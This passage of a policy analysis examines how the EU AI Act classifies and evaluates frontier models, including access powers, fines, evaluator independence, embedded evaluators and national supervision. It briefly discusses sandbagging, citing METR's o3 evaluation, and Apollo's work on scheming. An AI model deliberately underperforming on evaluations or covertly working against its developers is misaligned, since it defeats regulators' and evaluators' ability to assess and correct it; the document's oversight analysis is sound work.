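Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.75. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of its final answer alone.

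These measures can give different results. A modified model might answer as many questions correctly as the original, but not the same ones, which would lower CAPA without changing the profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act concerns a wide range of tasks, while CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks.

Their preferred measure would probably miss Hazel's change. Removing a model's refusals of dangerous requests doesn't add to its knowledge, so its capability profile should hardly change. The researchers recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a profile of tendencies for future work. CAPA might miss the change too, because they recommend counting only the probability that a model gives to the answer options, which would hide the original model's tendency to refuse. An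 evaluator would do better to give both models the same set of dangerous requests and compare how often each one helps.

Tests in broad domains can miss the effects of narrow training. If Hazel had trained the model on virology, tests in four broad domains might barely show the change, but CAPA on a set of virology questions could. Hazel's case therefore calls for several measures, chosen to suit the risk.

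Behavioural tests cost more than counting operations, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as compute, cost, the amount of data and the number of parameters changed. They think only experiments can establish how well a proxy works. In their example, researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter, measure the change in each model's profile and check whether the level of compression predicts that change. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment for the one-third rule. The study gives reasons to expect compute to predict such changes only loosely, since some fine-tuning methods use much less of it than others and removing a skill is easier than adding one.

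### A small model distilled from a larger one

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a documented case of distillation. DeepSeek took a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its much larger R1 model. In the JRC's generality study, the resulting model scored a little higher than GPT-4o but well below o1.

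Scaling down Epoch AI's estimate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gives about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. That is enough to meet the compute indicator for a general-purpose model, but only 15% of the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Even if each of DeepSeek's examples had been 10,000 tokens long, training on them would have added less than 0.1% to the model's training compute.

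By the compute indicator, DeepSeek would not be the provider of a model that it built and released under its own name. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat distillation as a form of fine-tuning, and DeepSeek was working on Alibaba's model. To exceed a third of the original compute, it would have had to train on about 6 trillion tokens. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate training data when the model is not being assessed for systemic risk, so DeepSeek's use of R1 would not count towards that threshold. The test of a significant change could still make DeepSeek the provider, because the training taught the model to reason step by step.

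The annex to the guidelines explicitly excludes the compute used for the original model from a distilled model's total, but DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring companies to count it. The firm's reading makes more sense for quantised models, which are the original weights stored at lower precision. It is too broad for distillation because it would put every model distilled from a 10^26 FLOP model above the threshold, even one that can only summarise emails.

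Designation under Annex XIII is the realistic way to bring a model like this into the category. The Commission could use benchmark results, which are easy to obtain because anyone can download and test the model. Those results would probably not support designating this model, because o1 was already on the market and clearly stronger. A later student that came much closer to the best models would be a better candidate.

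### How each kind of evidence would classify the three models

| Evidence | ESM3 (largest version) | Hazel's modified model | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP, so no presumption | The original is above 10^25 FLOP, but Hazel is below its one-third line | About 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so no presumption |
| General benchmarks | Text-based tests don't apply | About the same as the original | Ahead of GPT-4o but behind o1 |
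| Danger tests | Expert ratings suggest a risk, with no experiment behind them | Likely to show more help with dangerous requests | Would need results in each field of risk |
| Reach | Users of the API are countable; users of other versions don't bear on it | Hard to count if Hazel publishes the weights | Hard to count, because anyone can download it |

Better tests would help most with the distilled model, where the Commission's main difficulty is finding out how capable the model is. They would help much less with the other two. Even if a trial proved that ESM3 makes it easier to build a biological weapon, the model would still be outside Article 51 if it is not general-purpose. With Hazel, even if everyone agrees that the modified model is highly capable and more dangerous than the original, the Commission would still have to decide whether a company that supplied one-sixteenth of the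 total compute is responsible for it.

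## Evaluations the Commission can order or rely on

A provider holds much of the evidence about its own model, including some that outsiders can't reproduce, such as training logs or a version of the model without safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand this evidence. The Act covers requests for information in Article 91, tests of the model in Article 92, corrective measures in Article 93 and fines in Article 101.

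### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where it can find out what records exist.

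The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to comply with a request, without proving any other breach, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can do the same if the provider gives an incorrect or misleading answer.

In a dispute about classification, the obvious first step is an information request under Article 91. The Commission could ask Alder, the fictional company whose total was above or below 10^25 FLOP depending on what it counted, for its chip records and the number of tokens it generated during reinforcement learning. But a provider can only hand over information it has. If it has never tested whether its model can help with virology, Article 91 gives the Commission no clear power to make it run that test.

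### When the Commission may test a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks from systemic-risk models, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel

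The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. Before requesting access, it may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. The request must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

Classification is not one of the two purposes. Suppose a company called Aspen has trained a model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP and has not notified the Commission, but early users report that the model is as good as the best ones on sale. The AI Office can't investigate the model's systemic risks under the second purpose, because that purpose covers only models already classified as posing systemic risk.

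The Commission could rely on the first purpose to justify an evaluation. If Aspen's model has high-impact capabilities, Aspen already has the duties in Article 55, so the AI Office can't tell whether the company complies without finding out what the model can do. Aspen could object that this reasoning would let the Commission test any general-purpose model on suspicion. The Commission's best answer is that it must first ask for documents and explain why they were not enough. The Commission's position seems stronger, because otherwise a provider could avoid an evaluation by denying that its model was in the systemic-risk category.

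This argument doesn't work for a designation under Annex XIII. If Aspen's model is less capable but has an equivalent impact, Aspen has no Article 55 duties to breach until the Commission designates the model. The AI Office could instead test whether the results in Aspen's technical documentation are accurate, because every provider must document its testing unless the open-source exemption applies. It could then cite its findings in a designation. Aspen might object that the Commission had used the evaluation for a purpose other than the one it stated.

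The Commission can also test some models without using Article 92, by downloading open weights or buying access like any other customer. Customers who buy access, however, get the model with its safeguards on.

Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though the Act leaves some room for argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development, but a model can enter the systemic-risk category during training, as Larch's did in the earlier example. It would be strange if the duties applied from that day but the Commission couldn't check compliance until launch.

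### What access means in practice

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

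The Commission may request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, or more. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow to run thousands of tests. The provider must also remove any other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

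If necessary, the Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' tests. Otherwise the provider could see the questions and train the next version to answer them well, or badly if the provider wanted the model to stay below a capability threshold.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, illustrates why deep access matters. It cites METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model. METR had no access to o3's internal reasoning, so it could not have detected sandbagging. A Commission evaluator with the model's weights could look inside the model for signs of sandbagging and fine-tune it to stop it refusing requests, but neither technique is guaranteed to reveal a hidden ability.

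### Choosing the experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can select them through a public call, from a standing list or through public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn secure and confidential.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. A provider's objection to an expert is a ground for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

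A panel member who voted for a qualified alert could later evaluate the same model for the Commission. This could be a conflict, because the expert would be testing a suspicion he or she had already endorsed. The independence rules concern ties to providers, so they don't rule this out. Choosing a different expert would make the result easier to defend in court.

### Corrective measures

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93, as adopted in 2024, allows it to make a provider comply with the basic duties in Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. The Commission can also make a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can even restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

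The Commission would normally have to test a model before ordering its provider to reduce a risk, so testing has a legal role as well as value as evidence. The Commission could fine a provider for breaching Article 55 on the basis of documents alone. A provider can also settle by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

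In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and prima facie evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. The second condition may prevent the Commission from acting against a small but dangerous model outside the systemic-risk category, because its provider has no duties under Article 55 and may not have infringed the Act.

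A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to ban sales of a model. The Act authorised the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, and a sales ban arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions and that the regulation only sets out how to impose them quickly. The General Court's ruling against the Digital Services Act fee shows that the Commission can lose a case by using the wrong legal instrument.

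### Fines and the right to reply

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, so a company that estimated its compute honestly and carefully should have a defence even if the estimate later proves wrong.

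The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider can attach its test results.

The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. The provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they can't share it with the provider. They have to tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or the three years after it.

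These rules could determine the outcome of a dispute over whether a provider should have notified its model. To prove that the model matched the most advanced ones, the Commission might rely on a rival's unpublished test results. The provider's engineers, who know the model best, would see only a redacted version. An outside expert would have to work out whether the rival's model was tested with a better harness or given more attempts, and could explain any such problem to the provider only in general terms.

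The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Suppose an infringement ends on 1 March 2027. The period would run until March 2032, but if the Commission requested access to the model in June 2030, a new five-year period would begin. Further requests could restart the period again, but the Commission would have to impose the fine by March 2037, not counting any time the case spent in court. For a continuing infringement, which a failure to notify would probably be, the five years start only when the infringement ends. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

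### What changed after the April 2026 comments

Uuk welcomed the broad access powers in the draft regulation and recommended changes elsewhere. The final text meets few of his requests in full.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Published declarations of interest covering three years and close family | Requires the kind of declaration that members of the scientific panel make |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion of experts with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months | No automatic exclusion |
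| A 12-month ban on joining a provider after the appointment | No ban |
| Mandatory dismissal of experts who lose their independence | The Commission "may" dismiss them |
| Interim measures at any stage, explicitly including models already on sale | Available only before proceedings open; no explicit mention of models already on sale |
| Confidentiality for businesses that complain about a provider | No specific protection of their identity |
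| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies | Refers to such payments but gives no grounds or limits |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not mentioned, but access can match or exceed what employees have |

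The last gap is probably the least serious, because a developer's employees often work with versions that have no safeguards. The lack of rules on periodic penalties is a bigger problem. A company that delays access for six months may have replaced the model by then, and a single later fine gives it less reason to hurry than a penalty that grows each day.

Uuk wanted to let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules after that. He argued that few qualified people were available and that industry experience was useful. The Commission kept the flexibility but didn't adopt the stricter rules. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years.

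The lack of published results affects classification most directly. If the Commission tested a model and decided not to designate it, other providers would learn nothing about how the Commission compares models with the frontier.

### Four sources of evaluation

The Commission can also rely on evaluations it did not order. The main sources of these evaluations differ in who controls the evaluator and how much the evaluator can see.

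| Source | Independence | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own reports | None | Complete | Paid by the provider |
| Evaluators hired by the provider | Varies with the contract and the hope of future work | Often limited and brief | Usually paid by the provider |
| Experts appointed by the Commission | Strongest, although past industry ties are possible | Set by the Commission, but limited to the model concerned | Staff or expert time, plus computing |
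| Embedded evaluators | Varies with funding and editorial control | Potentially extends to staff, internal systems and unreleased models | High, because teams stay for months |

The people who write a signatory's reports under the Code have full access, but their employer wants to release the model. The reports are most useful as a starting point because they contain specific claims the Commission can check. They rarely help with classification because a provider writes them only after it accepts that its model is in the systemic-risk category.

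The Code also requires outside assessment in some circumstances, but financial ties to the company being assessed can compromise it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees. They warn that an AI evaluator may come to depend on one company's contracts, hold its shares or hope for a job there. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who sponsored two new laws on AI auditors, raised the same concern about evaluators' contracts in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

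Hired evaluators also often receive limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means. A negative result from such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, even if the evaluator is honest.

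### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and in October published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

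That last requirement is difficult to meet when the provider pays the evaluator. A score has an advantage over a pass or fail here because it can rate an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one provider differently from one that earns 80%. Participants asked the AI Office to clarify the proposed scoring system and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office describes its position as provisional.

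The scoring system would not cover experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the requirements for these experts. The Commission could therefore appoint an expert who would score poorly if hired by a provider. Using one standard for both groups of experts would be simpler and easier to justify.

### Evaluators inside the company

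The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. On 27 November 2026, it invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* cites a public letter by the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organisations) and a white paper by the research organisation GovAI as examples of the approach.

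The call asks what access evaluators should have to training data and incident records, among other things, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long they should stay, when a provider may delay or redact their findings, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is strongest for loss of control. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests shortly before release miss risks that arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. According to the paper, testing the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

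Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. It applies this approach to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Testing specific claims gives evaluators a clear question and makes it harder for a company to rely on vague assurances. However, a developer could leave out its most doubtful claims unless the evaluators help choose them.

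The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators' independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations and let them disclose disagreements. The document doesn't forbid companies from paying for evaluations.

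*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions how independent the forum's members are, describing close ties through donors, board members and former employees of AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's separate independence standard misses recent employment and pending job offers, and can't prevent an evaluator from softening its findings to be invited back. Such ties don't prove that any particular finding is wrong, but they make it risky for the Commission to base a contested decision on one evaluator's judgement when others can't inspect the evidence.

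The first agreements to embed outside evaluators fall short of the ideal. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

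UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and see code and training results. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which seems to conflict with the forum's condition about other commercial business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funding.

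Unlike ordinary testers, embedded evaluators who can read the training logs could help with classification by confirming how much compute a model took, how much of it went into reinforcement learning and whether a larger parent model supplied the training data. These checks don't require judging how dangerous the model is. But OpenAI's pilot focuses on alignment and safeguards. The companies that have volunteered also already have models far above the threshold, and a company hoping to stay below it has little reason to volunteer.

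The Commission could try to order a similar arrangement, since it can demand employee-level access and the regulation sets no maximum length. However, Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", not a company's staff or its other models. The Commission could add written questions under Article 91, but these are a poor substitute for watching engineers work.

### Can the AI Office do this itself?

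The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, and they have many tasks besides testing models. If the office sent six people to each provider, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI, it would need 30 to 90 people at once for the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected in the systemic-risk category. It can't evaluate every frontier model this way, and it would need outside experts even for a few.

Computing adds to the cost. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, excluding engineers' time. The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand adequate speed from a provider but doesn't specify who pays for the computation. Even with ample funds, the results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies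 loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that ensuring they do is very difficult.

The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators, drawn from workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, and it can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel. But the organisations with the most experience often work for the companies whose models they would evaluate. If the Commission wanted Apollo or METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in 2027, it would have to consider their contracts with OpenAI. The same would apply if the model were Google's, because the rule covers ties to any provider.

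These limits favour narrow evaluations. For Aspen's model, the AI Office could first request the compute records, then run the model without safeguards on a few tests that the leading models have already taken. This would require far fewer people than an embedded team, and the results would directly help the AI Office judge whether the model matches the most advanced ones.

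## How supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities

National authorities, as well as the AI Office, collect evidence about frontier models. Each of the 27 member states must appoint authorities to check AI systems, including those that hospitals, banks and schools buy from model developers or build on their models. These authorities can't classify a model, but they may be the first to learn that several products share a fault or that thousands of businesses depend on the same model.

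### Ordinary market surveillance

For most products, EU law leaves enforcement to national authorities. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, gives them a common set of powers. If a Danish authority suspects that a toy contains a toxic dye, it can buy one, test it in a laboratory, demand the maker's safety documents and inspect the warehouse. It can then ban the toy, recall it or order the company to fix it. The authority shares its findings through an EU database, so the other 26 states can act without repeating the test.

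An authority can also ask its counterpart in another state for information or help. The counterpart may refuse if helping would significantly impair its own work, as Sweden notes in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of remarks by 21 governments on a draft of the Digital Omnibus.

The AI Act applies this system to AI products. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can order corrections, impose penalties, and see a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Any person or company can complain to them about a suspected breach.

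Buying a product and testing it works poorly for frontier models. A toy bought from a shop is the complete product, while someone who buys access to a model sees only its answers. A toy also has an intended use, so the authority knows what to test. Austria pointed out in its comments that compliance testing depends on a limited, specified purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

Classification would be especially hard to divide among 27 authorities, because it requires a comparison with the most advanced models. If each state chose its own tests and reference model, Spain could classify a model as posing systemic risk while Denmark did not. Each authority would also need experts to run the tests, and even the AI Office has trouble finding enough.

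### Who supervises what

The Act therefore takes models out of the national system. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers. The Digital Omnibus left that article alone but rewrote much of Article 75, which covers AI systems. In the 2024 version, the AI Office could already supervise a system if the same company had developed the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, now makes the office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

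- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or another company in its group developed both
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act

National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group: those related to regulated products such as medical devices, those for critical infrastructure, and those for the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

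| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose AI model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Mistral AI's own chatbot, running on its own model | AI Office |
| A tutoring app that an unrelated start-up builds on Mistral's model | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large online platform, whoever developed the model | AI Office |
| A medical device from the company that developed the model | National authority |
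| An unrelated employer's use of a chatbot | National authority |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The table includes the employer because the AI Office's exclusive power mostly covers providers. This power covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider.

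Some of the boundaries are unclear. The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions applies "insofar as" their systems fall under Article 74(6), but that paragraph covers only financial institutions. Article 74(8), which Austria had asked legislators to cite, covers police and border authorities. A court would probably try to give the exception some effect for police systems despite the wording. Czechia and Italy also complained that the draft did not define "undertaking", the word this article uses for a corporate group.

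The exceptions also apply only to the first group. On a literal reading, the AI Office would supervise a bank's credit-scoring tool if the tool were part of a very large shopping platform, even though a national financial supervisor would oversee the same tool on the bank's own website.

ChatGPT falls into both groups, since OpenAI developed the models behind it and the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine. Under one recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the amending law's explanatory paragraphs, the authorities may use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. If OpenAI had given the Commission detailed user data in such a case, the Commission might have to request the data again before using it to measure a model's reach. It could still cite figures that OpenAI has published.

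### Asking the AI Office to act

If the Dutch authority suspects that a chatbot supervised by the AI Office breaks the Act, it can't investigate the provider itself, but it can ask the AI Office to do so. The request must name the provider, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The authority sends it through its country's single point of contact, the body that each state appoints to deal with the others.

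The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. There is no deadline for finishing the case. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome to the Dutch contact point, leaving out confidential information.

If the AI Office refuses, the Dutch authority can do little. One government warned in its comments that this could create a "regulatory gap", because national authorities could not step in even if they still suspected a breach. The final text requires the office to give reasons but does not return the case to the national authority.

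The AI Office has duties to national authorities too. Before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authority responsible for each market concerned, though that authority cannot veto the action. The office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate". The February draft said only that it "may" consult them, and Austria had asked for the stronger wording.

Reports of serious incidents follow a less sensible route. If the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the provider reports incidents to the office, which must pass the information to the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company's legal representative was in Ireland and its chatbot harmed someone in Portugal, Article 75 would require the office to tell Ireland but not Portugal. Portugal had asked how the new rule would work for incidents that need a national response.

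### A fault in a diagnostic system

Most products built on frontier models come from companies other than the model's developer, so supervision of the product and the model is split. Suppose Birch, a fictional Portuguese company, sells hospitals a system that reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses. The system runs on a model from Maple, a fictional American developer. It goes on sale in September 2028, after the Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

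In November, the Finnish medical-device authority discovers that the system often misses blood clots when the notes are in Finnish. Birch may have written poor instructions for the model. Or the model may be bad at medical Finnish, in which case other companies' products could have the same fault.

The Finnish authority can demand Birch's technical documentation and the data Birch used to develop the system. It can also obtain the system's source code if it needs the code and other checks have not been enough. It would need Portugal's help to inspect Birch's offices. None of these steps would give it access to the internals of Maple's model, which Birch has never had.

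Maple must provide documentation to any company that builds on its model. The Omnibus also requires Maple and Birch to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that Birch needs to comply. Legal 500 notes that a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But they sign the agreement before anyone knows about the fault, so it might entitle Birch to the results of Finnish-language tests but not to the training data that would explain them.

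The duty to make an agreement covers open-source models too, although other open-source components are exempt. If Birch had downloaded the weights, Maple might not have known Birch existed. The Commission may also use a delegated act to limit some of these duties for medical devices, if medical-device law already gives equal protection.

**Finland and the AI Office.** Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus did not change, a national authority can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office can then enforce access, and it has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The four-month procedure does not apply because the AI Office does not supervise Birch's system.

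| Who asks | Whom | For what | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish authority | Birch | Documents, data and source code for the system | Birch doesn't know how the model works inside |
| Finnish authority | Portuguese authority | Information or an inspection | Portugal may lack the staff and refuse |
| Birch | Maple | Documentation and whatever the agreement covers | The agreement may not foresee this fault |
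| Finnish authority | AI Office | Information about the model | The office decides what is relevant and may not have it |
| AI Office | Maple | Documents, or access to test the model | The office needs a purpose that the model rules allow |

The last step is the most doubtful. The AI Office can request documents and test models mainly to check whether a provider meets its own duties, and an ordinary model provider has no general duty to make its model good at Finnish. If Maple's documentation claimed that the model handled Finnish medical texts reliably, the office could investigate whether that was true. If the documentation admitted the weakness, Maple would probably have complied, and Birch would be responsible for using the model anyway.

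Even without knowing the cause, the Finnish authority can still protect patients by ordering Birch to fix its system or stop selling it. But it can't order Maple to change the model. The Commission could do so only if Maple had breached its duties or the model posed a systemic risk, and missed clots in one language would hardly count as a systemic risk.

Classification affects what evidence exists. If Maple's model is in the systemic-risk category, Maple must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, so there may already be a record of similar cases. Otherwise, Maple has no such duty. Birch would report patient injuries mainly under medical-device law, so the AI Office might not learn of them until Finland asked for help.

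The authorities could shorten the process by working together. The AI Act allows national authorities to propose joint investigations with the Commission. Finland could share its test cases, and the AI Office could run the same notes through Maple's model without Birch's software. If the model alone made the same mistakes, the authorities would know to check other products that use it.

### Inspections of systems but not of models

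In some respects, the AI Office now has stronger powers over the systems it supervises than over models. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It must first tell the national authority and, where national law requires, get a court's permission. The court can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary. If a company obstructs the inspectors, the member state must help them, using the police if appropriate.

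Under Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, officials cannot enter an office to look for documents the provider has not handed over. The AI Office has the new inspection power only when it supervises systems under Article 75, and the Omnibus did not extend that power to models.

| Power | Systems under the AI Office | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises in the EU | Yes | None in Articles 91 to 93 |
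| Order a company to keep records | Yes | None in Articles 91 to 93 |
| Examine the product | Access to the system, with explanations | Access to the model, including its weights |
| Maximum fine | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Penalties that grow each day | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Possible, but without stated grounds or limits |
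| Recover the cost of an investigation | Yes, if the company broke the rules | None in Articles 91 to 93 |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. If the company refused an inspection of its chatbot, it would face a known cost that grew each day.

The Commission's lack of power to search a model provider's offices matters most for checking training compute. If Alder, the fictional company close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, understated its compute, the Commission could demand its logs but could not search for them.

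If Alder also had a chatbot and a Dublin office, the AI Office could inspect the Dublin office to investigate the chatbot, and its inspectors might come across the training logs. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models. Alder would object that the AI Office had used its inspection power over systems to get around its lack of that power over models. In competition law, the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission may open a new inquiry into something its inspectors find by chance. The same approach would let the AI Office follow up on the logs with a formal request, but not plan the inspection around them.

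Even a power to inspect model providers would apply only to premises in the EU, and many frontier developers keep their main records elsewhere. It would be more useful for supervising European developers and foreign ones that train or test models in Europe.

### How many authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

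The Future of Life Institute made a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. Twelve had partly done so, and six had appointed neither.

By 9 November, 15 months after the deadline, 16 member states had not finished appointing a supervisor, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The Commission confirmed that ten of them had made only provisional decisions. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had no authority. The remaining 11 member states had made a final decision.

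These counts of appointments don't show whether an authority has the money or staff to do its job. The early appointments went to very different bodies, including Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and Lithuania's communications regulator. Each has useful expertise, but none of those fields prepares an authority to work out whether a fault lies in a product or in the model behind it.

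The delays were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement limits the immediate damage, but other rules already apply. The first bans on harmful practices took effect in February 2025, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026. That month, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints.

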